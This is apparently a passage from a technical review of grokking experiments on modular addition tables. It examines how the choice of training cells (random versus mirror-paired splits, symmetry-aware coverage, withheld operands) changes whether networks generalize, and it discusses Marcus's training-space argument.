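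Their theory is better at predicting how much data a random split needs. In a hand-worked example with the numbers 0 to 5, they list eight training cells that fix the even spacing, but 2 + 4 appears twice, so seven of the 21 possible cells are enough. Random training sets generally need more cells. With the numbers 0 to 9, the probability that a random set fixes the spacing rises sharply at about 40% of the table, or 22 cells. The training time of real networks changes sharply at about the same point.

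The analysis by Liu and colleagues also suggests why training takes so long just above the threshold, which the circuit-efficiency account of Varma and colleagues leaves open. Liu and colleagues treat the vectors as moving to reduce the total squared error in the equations. When the training cells only just determine the spacing, some misalignments cause very little error, so they shrink slowly. Below the threshold, at least one misalignment causes no error and never shrinks. The predicted training times followed the same trend as those of real networks but did not match their values.

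### When only the names are missing

A learner could assume much more, namely that the table is addition modulo p and only the names are unknown. It would then have to work out which token stands for which number. This is a very strong assumption for a prime modulus. Chernev and Chernev (2026), in *On the Smallest Cayley Table Fill That Uniquely Determines a Group*, study the fewest cells needed to identify a group, a set with an operation that obeys the basic laws shared by addition and the reordering of objects. They treat two tables as the same if they differ only in the names. Only one group exists for each prime number of elements, so no cells are needed. Where several groups have the same size, the cells have to rule out the others. For example, three cells are enough to identify addition modulo 8.

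A learner that has to fill in an actual table still needs to know which symbol stands for which number. Suppose the numbers modulo 5 appear as the letters V, W, X, Y and Z, and the training cells are W + W = X and X + Y = V. W cannot be 0, because then W + W would be W. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero factor doesn't change the table of letters, so W can be set to 1, which makes X equal to 2. Y must then be 0, 3 or 4. If Y were 0, X + Y would be X, and if it were 4, X + Y would be 6, which is 1, or W. So Y is 3, V is 0 and Z is 4, the number left over, which means the two training cells determine all 25 cells of the table.

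One cell is not enough, because it contains at most three letters, and swapping the other two gives a different table that fits it equally well. For modulus 97, the same reasoning shows that at least 96 of the 97 tokens must appear in the training cells, which takes at least 32 cells. A chain of 95 cells is enough. W + W gives the token for 2, W plus that token gives the token for 3, and so on up to 96, which leaves one token for 0.

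The fewest cells that can fix the whole table, if someone chooses them well, are:

| What the learner assumes | Modulo 5 | Modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 9,409 |
| Each answer occurs once per row and column | 6 | 2,352 |
| Numbers have positions on a circle, and the positions add | 9 | 193 |
| Addition modulo p with unknown names | 2 | between 32 and 95 |

Modulo 5, the Latin property (no answer repeats within a row or column) helps more in working out the missing cells than the assumption that answers come from adding positions. Modulo 97, it helps far less than that assumption. Neither assumption implies the other. A learner that only adds positions doesn't start out knowing that answers can't repeat within a row, and in a small table that rule eliminates most of the options.

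### When someone else chooses the blanks

The counts above are for the most helpful cells, but a guarantee that holds whichever cells are missing covers very few blanks. Vojtěchovský's *Reconstruction of Group Multiplication Tables by Quadrangle Criterion* uses a rule that resembles the parallelogram equation. Two rows and two columns of a table cross at four cells, the corners of a rectangle. In an addition table, any three corners determine the fourth, because (a + b) + (c + d) = (a + d) + (c + b). So if two rectangles have the same answers at three matching corners, they have the same answer at the fourth, and a solver can copy that answer from one rectangle to fill a blank in the other.

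Vojtěchovský proves that this method can fill any n − 1 blanks in an n × n table when n is greater than 3, which is 96 blanks modulo 97. With n blanks, a whole row could be missing, and the method cannot recover it. He also reports a result by Drápal that a table of size 51 or more with labelled rows and columns can be reconstructed with about 6n blanks, if any method is allowed. Modulo 97, that is roughly 580 cells, or 6% of the table. Grokking experiments usually hold out far more, so whether the missing cells can be recovered depends on which ones they are. Vojtěchovský adds that the question of whether a table can be reconstructed has no definite meaning until someone specifies the type of table, the available data and the method.

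### The same network on two kinds of table

Held-out accuracy also measures how well a learner's assumptions match the table and the cells supplied. Two kinds of table can look equally regular when only their rows and columns are checked, yet give opposite results. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made ten versions of the addition table modulo 97 by shuffling its rows, columns and answers, then trained networks on part of each. All 30 runs generalized, with a median held-out accuracy of 100% to three decimal places. Shuffling makes no difference to a network that receives numbers only as symbols, but it makes the formula look much more complicated. One shuffled table needs 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial.

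For comparison, networks were also trained on random Latin squares, whose polynomials look just as complicated. All 24 runs fit their training cells, but all ended below 0.14% accuracy on the held-out cells, where guessing gives about 1%. A network can do worse than guessing because any answer it has already seen in the same row or column must be wrong.

This failure is partly due to the squares themselves. In *On the size of the minimum critical set of a Latin square*, Ghandehari, Hatami and Mahmoodian (2005) showed that some large Latin squares have no teaching set much smaller than the whole grid. Gu and colleagues prove a broader result about squares picked at random from all Latin squares. As the size grows, no procedure can fill in a fixed share of the missing cells from a fixed share of the table, because there are far more Latin squares than ways to fill in the training cells. At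 the size they tested, with 30% of a 97 × 97 grid for training, the bound rules out only accuracies above about 85%. They also used a different random construction for their test squares, so the theorem explains why the networks would struggle but not why they scored below 0.14%.

For addition, Gu and colleagues prove the reverse. They consider networks of a certain design that fit the training cells with a safe margin and have the smallest possible weights. For any fixed training fraction, as the modulus grows, every such network gets nearly all the missing cells right. The setup doesn't specify that the table is addition. The preference for small weights replaces the explicit assumptions above, because a network can compute the whole addition table with small weights. The result covers an idealized end point, which Gu and colleagues don't claim their trained networks reach.

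They also tested tables that follow a rule only in part. In one table of size 64, each number consists of a bit and a second component with 32 values. The bits add modulo 2, while the second components combine according to a random Latin square. Networks trained on about 30% of the table got the bit right in more than 98% of the missing answers, but their median accuracy on complete answers was at or below chance, so by the usual criterion they memorized the table.

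## Can two splits of the same size give opposite verdicts?

Two splits of the same size can give opposite verdicts, even for addition modulo 97, whose table has 9,409 cells. In one set of runs, Tian and colleagues assigned half of the cells to training at random. In another, they assigned the cells in mirror pairs, so that (a, b) and (b, a) were always on the same side of the split, with 4,705 cells in one part and 4,704 in the other. Both sets used the same two-layer transformer, optimizer settings and limit of 150,000 epochs. With the random split, the network grokked. With the paired split, held-out accuracy stayed low and held-out loss did not fall, and this held across ten random seeds and different paired splits. By the usual cut-offs, the network generalized with the random split and memorized with the paired one.

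A paired split is a structured holdout, meaning that the held-out cells follow a pattern, and random selection would almost never produce one. In a random half split, about 50% of mirror pairs have both members on the same side. The table has 4,656 such pairs, so this share is rarely more than two percentage points from 50%.

### What a mirror image gives away

Part of the difference between the two splits would appear even if the network were replaced by a lookup table that stores every training cell and applies the rule a + b = b + a. For a held-out cell (a, b) with a ≠ b, the table can look up (b, a) instead. In a random split with training fraction α, (b, a) is in the training set for about a fraction α of these cells, so the table gets about 30% of them right at α = 0.3 and about 50% at α = 0.5. When a split keeps (a, b) and (b, a) together, no held-out cell has its mirror image in the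 training set, so the table can only guess.

On a random half of a commutative table, a memorizer that can swap operands scores 50% rather than 1%. Tian and colleagues use the same 50% mark to separate comprehension from grokking. At α = 0.5, whether a run counts as prompt or late generalization can therefore depend on whether the network treats both operand orders alike from the start. At about α = 0.96, the same memorizer would pass their 95% cut-off and count as having generalized.

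Whether a network can use a training cell (a, b) to answer its held-out mirror image (b, a) depends on its design. Manir and Rupa's two-layer network does so automatically because it ignores the order of its operands. A transformer receives the positions of its operands and can store (a, b) and (b, a) as unrelated facts. This seems to have happened in Opus and Lu (2026), *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, where 16 transformers trained on a random 25% of the addition table modulo 113. All 16 memorized their training cells, and none generalized within 40,000 epochs. Their median held-out accuracy was 0.87%, close to the 0.885% expected from guessing. Two of the networks reached 4.6% and 5.8%, still far below the roughly 25% that looking up mirror images would have given.

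The swap rule also can't explain the whole late rise under the random split. It reaches only 50%, while the network of Tian and colleagues approached 99%, so the network also correctly answered cells whose mirror images were held out. At α = 0.5, these are about half of the held-out cells. Reporting accuracy on them separately would show how much of a score comes from mirror images.

### Counting pairs instead of cells

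If a network learns to treat (a, b) and (b, a) alike, training on both adds little over training on just one. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest measuring symmetry-aware coverage, the share of these mirror pairs with at least one member in the training set. A diagonal cell such as (3, 3) counts as a pair of its own.

For a random split, the coverage follows from α. The training set misses an off-diagonal pair only if both of its cells are held out, which happens with probability (1 − α)². It therefore covers such a pair with probability 1 − (1 − α)², or 2α − α². It covers a diagonal cell with probability α. Tian and colleagues weight these two probabilities by the share of cells on and off the diagonal:

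$$C(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{p} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{p}\right)(2\alpha - \alpha^2).$$

At α = 0.4, the training set covers 64% of the off-diagonal pairs, and including the diagonal lowers the total to 63.7%. This total weights the diagonal by its share of cells, 1/p. The definition counts pairs, and the diagonal makes up 2/(p + 1) of those. Using that share changes the total by less than 0.3 percentage points modulo 97.

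When a split trains on half the table and keeps a share r of the pairs together, half of the pairs kept together fall in the training set, and every separated pair has one member there. Leaving the diagonal aside, the coverage is r/2 + (1 − r) = 1 − r/2, which is 0.5 when every pair is kept together.

Tian and colleagues varied both kinds of split, lowering α in the random ones and lowering r from 100% towards the 50% that a random half has anyway. Here are the runs on either side of each change in outcome, together with the two original splits, in order of the coverage they report:

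| Split of the table modulo 97 | Share of cells in training | Coverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs kept together | 50% | 0.500 | No grokking |
| Random | 40% | 0.637 | No complete grokking |
| 70% of pairs kept together | 50% | 0.648 | No complete grokking |
| 60% of pairs kept together | 50% | 0.680 | Grokking |
| Random | 45% | 0.695 | Grokking |
| Random | 50% | 0.747 | Grokking |

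Coverage separates the failures from the successes, but the number of training cells doesn't. A network trained on a random 45% of the table grokked, while one trained on 50% failed when 70% of the pairs stayed together. The outcome changes between coverages of 0.637 and 0.695 in random splits, and between 0.648 and 0.680 in partly paired splits.

The figure of 0.680 appears to be an error. A direct count gives a coverage of 0.70 when 60% of the pairs are kept together, or 0.698 with the diagonal weighted as in the formula. The same calculation matches the other five values that Tian and colleagues list for these splits to within 0.001. Replacing 0.680 with 0.698 would make the two ranges match even more closely.

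The share of held-out cells with a mirror image in training, whose answers the lookup table can copy, explains the results less well. That share is 40% both for a random split with α = 0.4, which failed, and for a half-table split that keeps 60% of the pairs together, which grokked.

The evidence for coverage is still limited. Each change in outcome is located only to within a range about five points wide, and all of these runs use one operation, one modulus and one training recipe. Tian and colleagues make the claim only for modular addition. The boundary is also less sharp than the table suggests, because grokking returned gradually as the share of pairs kept together fell.

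### Two ways to count a training fraction

Published training fractions are not all taken over the same set of samples. Power and colleagues draw their training set from all ordered equations, so (a, b) and (b, a) are separate cells, and one can be in the training set while the other is held out. They found that commutative operations tend to need less data. Liu and colleagues treat i + j and j + i as one sample in their simplified network, which leaves p(p + 1)/2 samples instead of p². Every split made this way keeps both orders on the same side, so swapping the inputs of a training sample never gives the answer to a held-out one.

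Liu and colleagues found a threshold of 40% for adding the numbers 0 to 9, but they count a + b and b + a as one pair. On a large table, a random split of ordered cells covers 40% of these pairs with only about 23% of the cells. Liu and colleagues describe their threshold as agreeing with the findings of Power and colleagues, but Power and colleagues count ordered cells, so the same percentage gives the network much more information.

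The simplified network also shows that a network can generalize when pairs are kept together. It ignores the order of the operands, so separating a pair would give it nothing extra, yet it generalizes from a large enough share of the pairs.

### Does the paired half contain too little information?

Tian and colleagues argue that grokking requires the training cells to contain enough "effective information" to recover the task, and that a paired half contains less of it than a random half. The second claim is correct, since the paired half's 4,705 cells cover only about 2,377 distinct pairs, counting diagonal cells, while a random half covers roughly 3,540.

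In principle, though, 2,377 pairs are more than enough, since a learner that adds positions on a circle can determine the whole table from 193 well-chosen cells. Manir and Rupa's successful networks generalized from 1,882 random cells, which cover only about 1,700 pairs. When Opus and Lu trained 16 networks on a random 30% of the table modulo 113, 11 grokked, even though the coverage was 0.51, almost the same as in the paired split that never grokked.

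The share of the addition table a network must train on before it groks depends on the training recipe. Tian and colleagues follow Power and colleagues closely, with the important difference that they set weight decay to 0, while Power and colleagues used 1 in most experiments. Even with random splits, the network of Tian and colleagues needed more than 40% of the table, about twice what was enough for Manir and Rupa.

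A theorem by Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, suggests why this might matter. It covers training with a small penalty on the weights, such as weight decay. If the penalty favours the general solution, the delay between memorizing and generalizing is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the strength of the penalty. The network of Tian and colleagues had no such penalty. Its only explicit regularization was dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the units at each step. The theorem doesn't cover dropout. The learning rate also fell from 0.001 to 0.0001 during the run. A network trained this way could look stuck at epoch 150,000 while still moving slowly towards the rule.

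In Tian and colleagues' paired runs, some of the wave frequencies that the clock algorithm uses stood out from the rest, though much less clearly than in the grokked network. They take this as a warning that such frequencies can suggest progress even when held-out accuracy is not improving. But Nanda and colleagues saw the clock algorithm form over thousands of epochs while test loss stayed flat, so the faint frequencies could also be an early stage of grokking that training ended too soon to complete. A much longer paired run, or one with weight decay, would help distinguish these explanations.

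The paired runs also show that a slingshot, a sudden spike in the training loss late in training, doesn't guarantee that a network will generalize. Slingshots appeared in these runs too, although Thilak and colleagues had associated them with grokking.

Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency account doesn't clearly predict either outcome. If the memorizing circuit stores (a, b) and (b, a) separately, the paired half takes as much weight to memorize as the random half, and the verdict should not change. If the circuit stores each pair once, the paired half needs about a third fewer entries, which makes memorizing more competitive and fits the result. However, the account relies on weight decay, which these runs lacked.

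### Low-loss regions

Tian and colleagues also offer a broader explanation based on low-loss regions. The low-loss region of a set of cells contains every weight setting at which the loss on those cells is below a chosen threshold. Training moves the weights into the training cells' region. If they land outside the held-out cells' region, the network has memorized. If they later drift into the overlap, it groks. If the two regions nearly coincide, the weights enter both at once, and training and held-out accuracy rise together.

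Tian and colleagues call the regions misaligned when they differ substantially, and they consider misalignment the root cause of grokking. The regions depend only on the network, the data and the loss function. Learning rate, weight decay and starting weights affect the path that training takes through them. On this view, grokking is a sign that training data are scarce for a network of that size, not evidence of a hidden ability.

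The explanation is right only if the weights can move far without the loss rising, and there is some evidence that they can. Tian and colleagues trained pairs of networks separately on the full table modulo 97, then searched for a path through weight space between them. In ten repetitions they found paths on which accuracy stayed above 99.85%. They conjecture that the low-loss region for the full table is connected.

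But in Tian and colleagues' scheme, both memorization and grokking require misaligned regions, so misalignment doesn't distinguish the random split from the paired one. Grokking also requires the training cells to carry enough information for the difficulty of the task, and the paired split is supposed to fail this condition. Tian and colleagues have no formal measure of that information and use coverage as a stand-in.

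Part of the claim is also true almost by definition. If the two regions coincide, no weights exist that fit the training cells and fail on the held-out cells, so neither memorization nor grokking can happen. The open question is how far the regions overlap in a particular experiment. Nobody can compute that directly, because it would mean mapping a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

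Tian and colleagues therefore use two indirect measurements. In the first, they train with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and count how many runs end in each of the four learning phases. They take fewer memorizing runs as a sign of better alignment, and they apply the method mainly to tables of increasing size. In the second, they test how easily they can update the weights to lower the training loss while raising the held-out loss. This is easy on the smallest table they tried. On larger tables, the network increasingly fails to fit the training cells, and they acknowledge that this could reflect a general difficulty in training rather than better alignment.

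Both measurements used random splits. The natural test of whether the regions are related to the opposite verdicts would be to measure the two halves of a paired split the same way and compare them with two random halves.

### Distribution shift and the choice of samples

Carvalho, Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking Explained* that grokking comes from distribution shift, a difference in make-up between training and test data. On their account, small training sets are associated with grokking because taking few samples is a convenient way to produce such a shift.

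Carvalho and colleagues ran their experiments on artificial clusters of points, not modular arithmetic. One data set has four classes of two clusters each, with all the clusters equally far apart. When they removed a cluster from training entirely, the networks got stuck on a plateau. When they put back a small fraction of its points and kept the total number of training points the same, the networks generalized late. In the other data set, each class has ten clusters that lie close together, and the networks still generalized late when some clusters were missing from training. Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the remaining clusters.

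A mirror pair resembles a cluster with two members. A random half of the table leaves exactly one member in training for about half of the pairs, while a paired half removes whole pairs. The results on equally distant clusters would therefore suggest the failure that Tian and colleagues found. But the pairs in an addition table are related. For instance, the pair for 3 + 4 has the same answer as the pairs for 2 + 5 and 1 + 6. That makes the table more like the data set with neighbouring clusters, where networks recovered the missing ones. The account doesn't settle in advance which comparison is right.

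It isn't clear that a paired split creates a distribution shift in the ordinary sense. It chooses pairs at random, so it doesn't favour any operand or answer, and the training and test sets have much the same make-up even though they share no pairs.

The cluster experiments also have weaknesses. Carvalho and colleagues multiplied all the starting weights by eight, and earlier work had already produced grokking with large starting weights and a little weight decay. They write in the text that balanced sampling produces grokking only for quite small training sets, but in a caption that it does so at every size. They also announce a test on handwritten digits but don't give its results.

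Notsawo and colleagues study a problem closer to filling in a table. In matrix completion, one of the problems they consider, the learner has to recover a grid of numbers from some of its entries, knowing only that the grid has a simple hidden structure. In their example, every row of a 10 × 10 grid is a blend of two basic rows, and the learner sees 70 of the 100 entries. The error on those entries falls first, and the error on the whole grid falls much later. They report that, with the number of samples fixed, a suitable choice of samples can greatly shorten this delay, and that data selection alone can also amplify grokking. Like the paired-split experiment, these results suggest that the number of samples isn't all that matters. They don't show that the same selection rules work for addition, and the modular-addition network the paper describes was trained on a random 40% of the table.

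### One split, many seeds

If the choice of training cells can change the verdict, so can the random seed used to pick them. Experimenters usually train several networks and report how many grok, but those networks often share one split.

Opus and Lu trained 16 networks at each of three training fractions. None grokked with 25% of the table, 11 did with 30%, and all 16 did with 40%. (The study's main analysis compared the weights of separately trained networks using a method that turned out to be faulty, but the accuracy counts don't depend on it.) Each fraction had only one split, and the smaller training sets were not subsets of the larger ones, so the runs can't show whether the networks did better because they had more cells or because they had a luckier selection. Opus and Lu call fraction and split "completely confounded" and recommend several splits for each fraction, preferably nested.

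Across random splits of the same size, the number of mirror pairs covered typically varies by about 17 out of 6,441 pairs modulo 113, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Going from 25% to 30% of the table raises coverage by about seven points, so an unlucky set of mirror pairs can't explain the jump from no grokked networks to 11. A split could be unlucky in other ways, though, and close to the limit a small effect may be enough. The 11 networks that grokked with 30% of the table did so between epochs 28,861 and 37,838, and training stopped at 40,000, so modestly slower learning could have kept several of them from grokking in time.

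Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, used far more runs, training 50 networks for each combination of 13 prime moduli and 10 training fractions, but all 50 shared one split. As they point out, the spread among the 50 therefore reflects the starting weights and the course of training, not the choice of cells. Their error bars don't show how much the results would vary with another random split of the same size.

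For addition, the estimated transition comes at a training fraction of about 0.39 in the main sweep and 0.42 in a denser one. The different moduli necessarily had different splits but gave similar estimates, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split.

Starting weights alone can matter a great deal, as the wide spread among Manir and Rupa's five runs on one fixed split showed. Tian and colleagues varied both the split and the seed across their ten paired runs, so their negative result doesn't rest on a single selection of cells, but the spread they plot combines the effects of both. Separating these effects requires training several networks on each of several splits.

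## What happens when a whole operand is left out of training?

A random split gives every number about the same exposure, but an experimenter can instead withhold one number completely. In addition modulo 97, holding out every cell with 7 as an operand removes 193 cells (a row and a column that share one cell) and leaves 9,216, or 98% of the table, for training. A network with symbol encoding should score only about 1% on the held-out cells, so it would count as a memorizer by the usual cut-offs. Yet Manir and Rupa's transformer generalized from a random 20% of the same table.

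The network looks up a vector for each number, and a training cell adjusts only the vectors of the numbers it contains. Power and colleagues write that the network learns about the numbers "only from their interactions with other elements", and here 7 has none. Its vector therefore keeps its random starting values, or shrinks if training uses weight decay. Power and colleagues mostly used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which multiply an unused vector by 0.999 at every step, so after 10,000 steps it has less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size. The clock algorithm needs the angle of 7 on each of its circles, which this vector doesn't contain. A network could run the algorithm perfectly on the other 96 numbers, and its answers to sums that involve 7 would still be guesses.

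On paper, though, the missing cells are easy to fill. Here is the table modulo 5 without the operand 3:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | | 1 |
| **3** | | | | | |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | | 3 |

Each answer occurs once per column, so the blank in the first column must be 3, and the next two must be 4 and 0. Elimination fills the rest of the row, then the column. This works for any modulus as long as only one number is missing. With two missing numbers, swapping their blank rows gives another valid table, so elimination can't determine which is correct. Training a network only on the filled cells doesn't reward elimination, because the loss doesn't depend on the vector for 3.

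When 3 is left out as an operand, it still appears in training as an answer, for instance to 1 + 2. In the usual set-up this doesn't help the network learn 3 as an operand, because the answer is only an output. It might help in a network that used the same vectors for input and output numbers, because the angle learned for the answer 3 would also serve for the operand.

Withholding a few numbers can also change whether a network that otherwise generalizes well is said to generalize. Suppose the network trains on a random half of the cells that don't involve 7, and later gets the other half right but fails on the 193 cells with 7. Its held-out accuracy is about 96%, which is above the 95% cut-off used by Tian and colleagues but below the 98% cut-off in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. If the experimenter withholds two numbers, the accuracy drops to about 92%, below both cut-offs.

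### How rarely a random split leaves a number out

A given number is an operand in 2p − 1 cells, and a random split holds out each one with probability 1 − α. The chance that it holds out all of them is therefore about

$$(1-\alpha)^{2p-1}.$$

For p = 97 and α = 0.05, the chance that a given number never appears as an operand in a random training split is about 5 in 100,000, so roughly one split in 200 is missing at least one of the 97 numbers. At α = 0.2, the share Manir and Rupa used, the chance for a given number is about 2 in 10¹⁹, and each number typically appears in 39 training cells. A random split misses one number on average only when α falls to about 2.3%, or 220 training cells.

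Random splits are more likely to leave out an operand entirely when the table is small. In Liu and colleagues' addition of the numbers 0 to 9, each number occurs in only ten of the 55 cells. At their threshold of 22 training cells, about 3% of random splits leave some number out.

A random split is more likely to miss a number in one operand position than in both. If a fraction α of the cells is used for training, the chance that 7 never appears as the first operand is about (1 − α)^p. For arithmetic modulo 97, that is 0.7% at α = 0.05 and negligible at α = 0.2. Some experimenters require every token in a test cell to occur somewhere in training, but with ordinary random splits this rule almost never excludes anything.

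### Marcus's training space

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described this limit in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), long before anyone trained a network to grok. He treats each input as a list of features that are either on or off. An input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if that combination never did, and outside it if any value never occurred. Under symbol encoding, "the first operand is 7" is one such feature. A cell held out by a random split is therefore almost always inside the training space, while a cell with a withheld operand is outside it.

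Marcus's main example is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. He trained a small feedforward network to copy strings of ten binary digits. It learned the task when it trained on all 1,024 strings. When it trained only on strings ending in 0, which represent even numbers, it copied a string of ones but changed the last digit to 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. People he tested informally copied the final 1 without trouble.

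The training algorithm explains the failure. It changes the weight leaving an input unit by an amount proportional to that unit's activation, so the weights leaving a unit that is always at zero never change. Marcus calls this input independence. He also identifies output independence, meaning that the algorithm adjusts the weights into one output unit without using the targets of the others, so learning to copy nine digits doesn't teach the network to copy the tenth. Only input independence matters for a missing operand, because all 97 answers still occur in training.

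More experience of the same kind doesn't help, and experience on another task may not either. Marcus taught a network to copy all the strings, both even and odd, then trained it to reverse only even ones, and it still failed to reverse odd ones. He doesn't call such answers mistakes, because a network trained to copy only strings ending in 0 is extending a pattern that held in every training example.

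*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2003), makes the argument more precise by distinguishing two ways to encode a variable. A network that encodes a variable as the activation of a single input unit can copy any number once it has the right weight, and it can hardly avoid generalizing. A network that spreads the variable over many units can represent the same rule, but standard training teaches it the rule only for the units that have been used.

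Symbol encoding uses p units to represent each operand. If the experimenter instead encoded each number as a point on a circle, the input for an unseen 7 would include its position, but the encoding would also supply much of the structure that grokking experiments are meant to show the network discovering.

### The replies to Marcus

In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, a 1998 conference reply, Elman accepted the technical point but denied that it was a flaw. He compared a network that has never been trained on a feature to a cat raised without horizontal stripes, which fails to develop neurons sensitive to horizontal edges. He added that the problem is especially severe when each item has its own unit, and that people in such experiments have a lifetime of experience with the features that make up the test items.

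That objection partly holds for the operation table. A person who can add 7 to an unfamiliar number has seen 7 before. If the table used arbitrary letters, the same person couldn't work out the results for a letter that appears in none of the filled cells, except with the elimination trick.

McClelland and Plaut raised a related doubt about Marcus's evidence from infants. Seven-month-olds who had listened to made-up sentences with a pattern such as "ga na ga" paid more attention to new words in a different pattern. Marcus took this as evidence of abstract rules, but McClelland and Plaut argued that statistical learning could explain it.

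Later experiments changed the encoding. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) tested whether networks could recognize words made of two identical letters when the letters were new.

*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) set up a similar test, training networks on the words AA to XX and then presenting words with letters the networks had never seen. The networks failed completely when each letter had its own unit, and they did no better with a second code that also shared nothing between letters. They partly succeeded with a code that described each letter by three active units, so that letters overlapped.

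*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) attributes this failure to the architecture. A standard fully connected network has no bias toward copying over other mappings, but an architecture with such a bias could extend copying to a new feature. The equivalent for addition would be a network that computes each number's vector by rotating the previous number's vector by a fixed angle. It would place 7 correctly even if no training cell contained 7.

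### Missing from one position only

Elman was more interested in a different kind of gap. His network learned to predict the next word in simple sentences, and in its 1,000 training sentences "boy" appeared as a subject but never as a direct object. After 5,000 training trials the network still didn't predict "boy" after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 it did, because its internal representation of "boy" had come to resemble those of "girl", "Sue" and "Bob". The network was less likely to fill the gap if "boy" was very common in other positions.

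Marcus answered that this function isn't one-to-one, since many words can follow the same phrase. The same objection applies to addition. A network can treat "boy" like "girl", but every row of an addition table is different, so it can't reuse the answers for 6 or 8 when it adds 7.

The arithmetic version holds out the row for 7 and keeps its column, so the network sees 3 + 7 but never 7 + 3. What it can infer depends on how it stores its operands:

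- Manir and Rupa's feedforward networks ignore the order of the operands. One that had only memorized its training cells would get 96 of the 97 held-out cells right, missing only 7 + 7. The 95% cut-off would count it as having generalized.
- The network in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) computes $W\phi(Ue_a + Ve_b) + \mu$, where U and V are separate weight tables for the first and second operands. The entry for 7 in U would get no training, so the network would have to guess, as if 7 were missing altogether.
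- A transformer usually has one vector per number and adds information about position. If it learned the clock algorithm, the column for 7 would give that vector the right angle, and the network could probably use it in the first position as well.

Nobody seems to have published this test on a grokked network, so the transformer case is a prediction.

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) shows that networks with separate weights for each position can generalize to a cell without training on its mirror image. It trained ten networks on 55% of the table modulo 61, with every cell and its mirror image on the same side of the split, and only one failed on its final accuracy. But every number still appeared in both positions in the training cells.

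### Present in only a few cells

A learner that adds angles needs only one training cell to work out the angle of a new number. Given the angles of 3 and 10, the cell 7 + 3 = 10 fixes the angle of 7, and the rest of 7's row and column follow.

If a network already runs the clock algorithm, training on a single cell that contains 7 pushes the vector for 7 toward the right angle on every circle, because the score for the right answer is highest there. Early in training, the network doesn't yet run the clock algorithm, and the vector's many adjustable values can fit one or two cells in ways that don't carry over to the others. Later training might correct this, but experiments on random splits can't show whether it does, because they rarely leave a number with fewer than 20 training cells modulo 97.

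The failures of Wang and colleagues' networks on their four-column state–action table are closer to this case, but the operations in that table differ from column to column, so they are only loosely comparable to addition.

### Numbers built from digits

For a network that reads numbers as strings of digits, an unseen number is a new arrangement of familiar tokens. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, using ordinary rather than modular addition and a transformer with 10.6 million parameters.

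They began by comparing addition with matrix completion, the problem of filling in a grid's missing entries, which Notsawo and colleagues also studied. In an ordinary addition table, the entry in row i and column j is i + j, so row i equals i times the row 1, 1, 1, … plus the row 1, 2, 3, …. Because every row is a combination of the same two rows, the table has rank 2. (The modular table doesn't have rank 2, because its sums wrap around, but the table of cos(w(a + b)) does, by the identity the clock algorithm uses.) For a 100 × 100 table, a standard rank-2 completion algorithm began to succeed at around 1,500 filled cells, and the transformer learned to add almost perfectly at about the same number.

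The algorithm can't recover an empty row, because any combination of the two fixed rows would fit it. Lee and colleagues therefore withheld 100, 200 or 500 randomly chosen numbers of up to three digits. When the network wrote its answers with the units digit first, it scored 100% on sums involving the excluded numbers, even with half of the numbers missing.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the network generalizes far better than matrix completion. The comparison is uneven because the network received digits, while the algorithm received only row and column labels, equivalent to symbol encoding. After they removed 500 random numbers, each digit still occurred in each position in about 50 of the remaining ones. The result shows that the network can combine digits, but not that a network could recover a number represented only as a symbol.

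Their next experiment is closer to a missing operand. They withheld the digit 5 from one position and tested sums with a 5 there:

| Position without a 5 in training | Ordinary answers: all digits seen | Ordinary answers: 5 withheld | Units-first answers: all digits seen | Units-first answers: 5 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 87.5% | 76.7% | 99.9% | 66% |
| Tens | 88.7% | 78.5% | 99.95% | 94.2% |
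| Hundreds | 91.8% | 83.5% | 100% | 85.5% |

Accuracy fell in every case but stayed far above zero, so the network carried over some of what it had learned about 5 in the other positions.

*Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks* (2019) reports a sharper failure in a network that added pictures of numbers from 0 to 99. The network could add numbers it had never seen when any single number was withheld from training. It could also do so when 33 to 37 and 62 to 68 were all withheld, though most of its errors were too low by ten, a sign of trouble with carrying. When 60 to 69 were withheld, its accuracy collapsed. Withholding 60 to 69 removes only 1,900 of the 10,000 cells, compared with 2,256 for the two shorter ranges, but it is harder because 6 never appears in the tens position of an operand, and seeing 6 in the units position didn't help.

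Writing numbers as digits also makes a random split an easier test. Adding two-digit numbers by hand takes at most 200 local rules, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) found that a lookup table of the local rules seen in a random 80% of two-digit sums answers the other 20% perfectly. The table fails when the split withholds particular digit pairs or carry patterns. Withholding one operand, such as 57, would be no harder than a random split, because sums of other numbers contain every rule the table needs.

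These results may not transfer to addition modulo 97, where the point at which sums wrap around doesn't line up with their digits. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) writes modulo-97 sums as characters, but it trains on a random half of the ordered pairs, so every number still appears in about 97 training cells.

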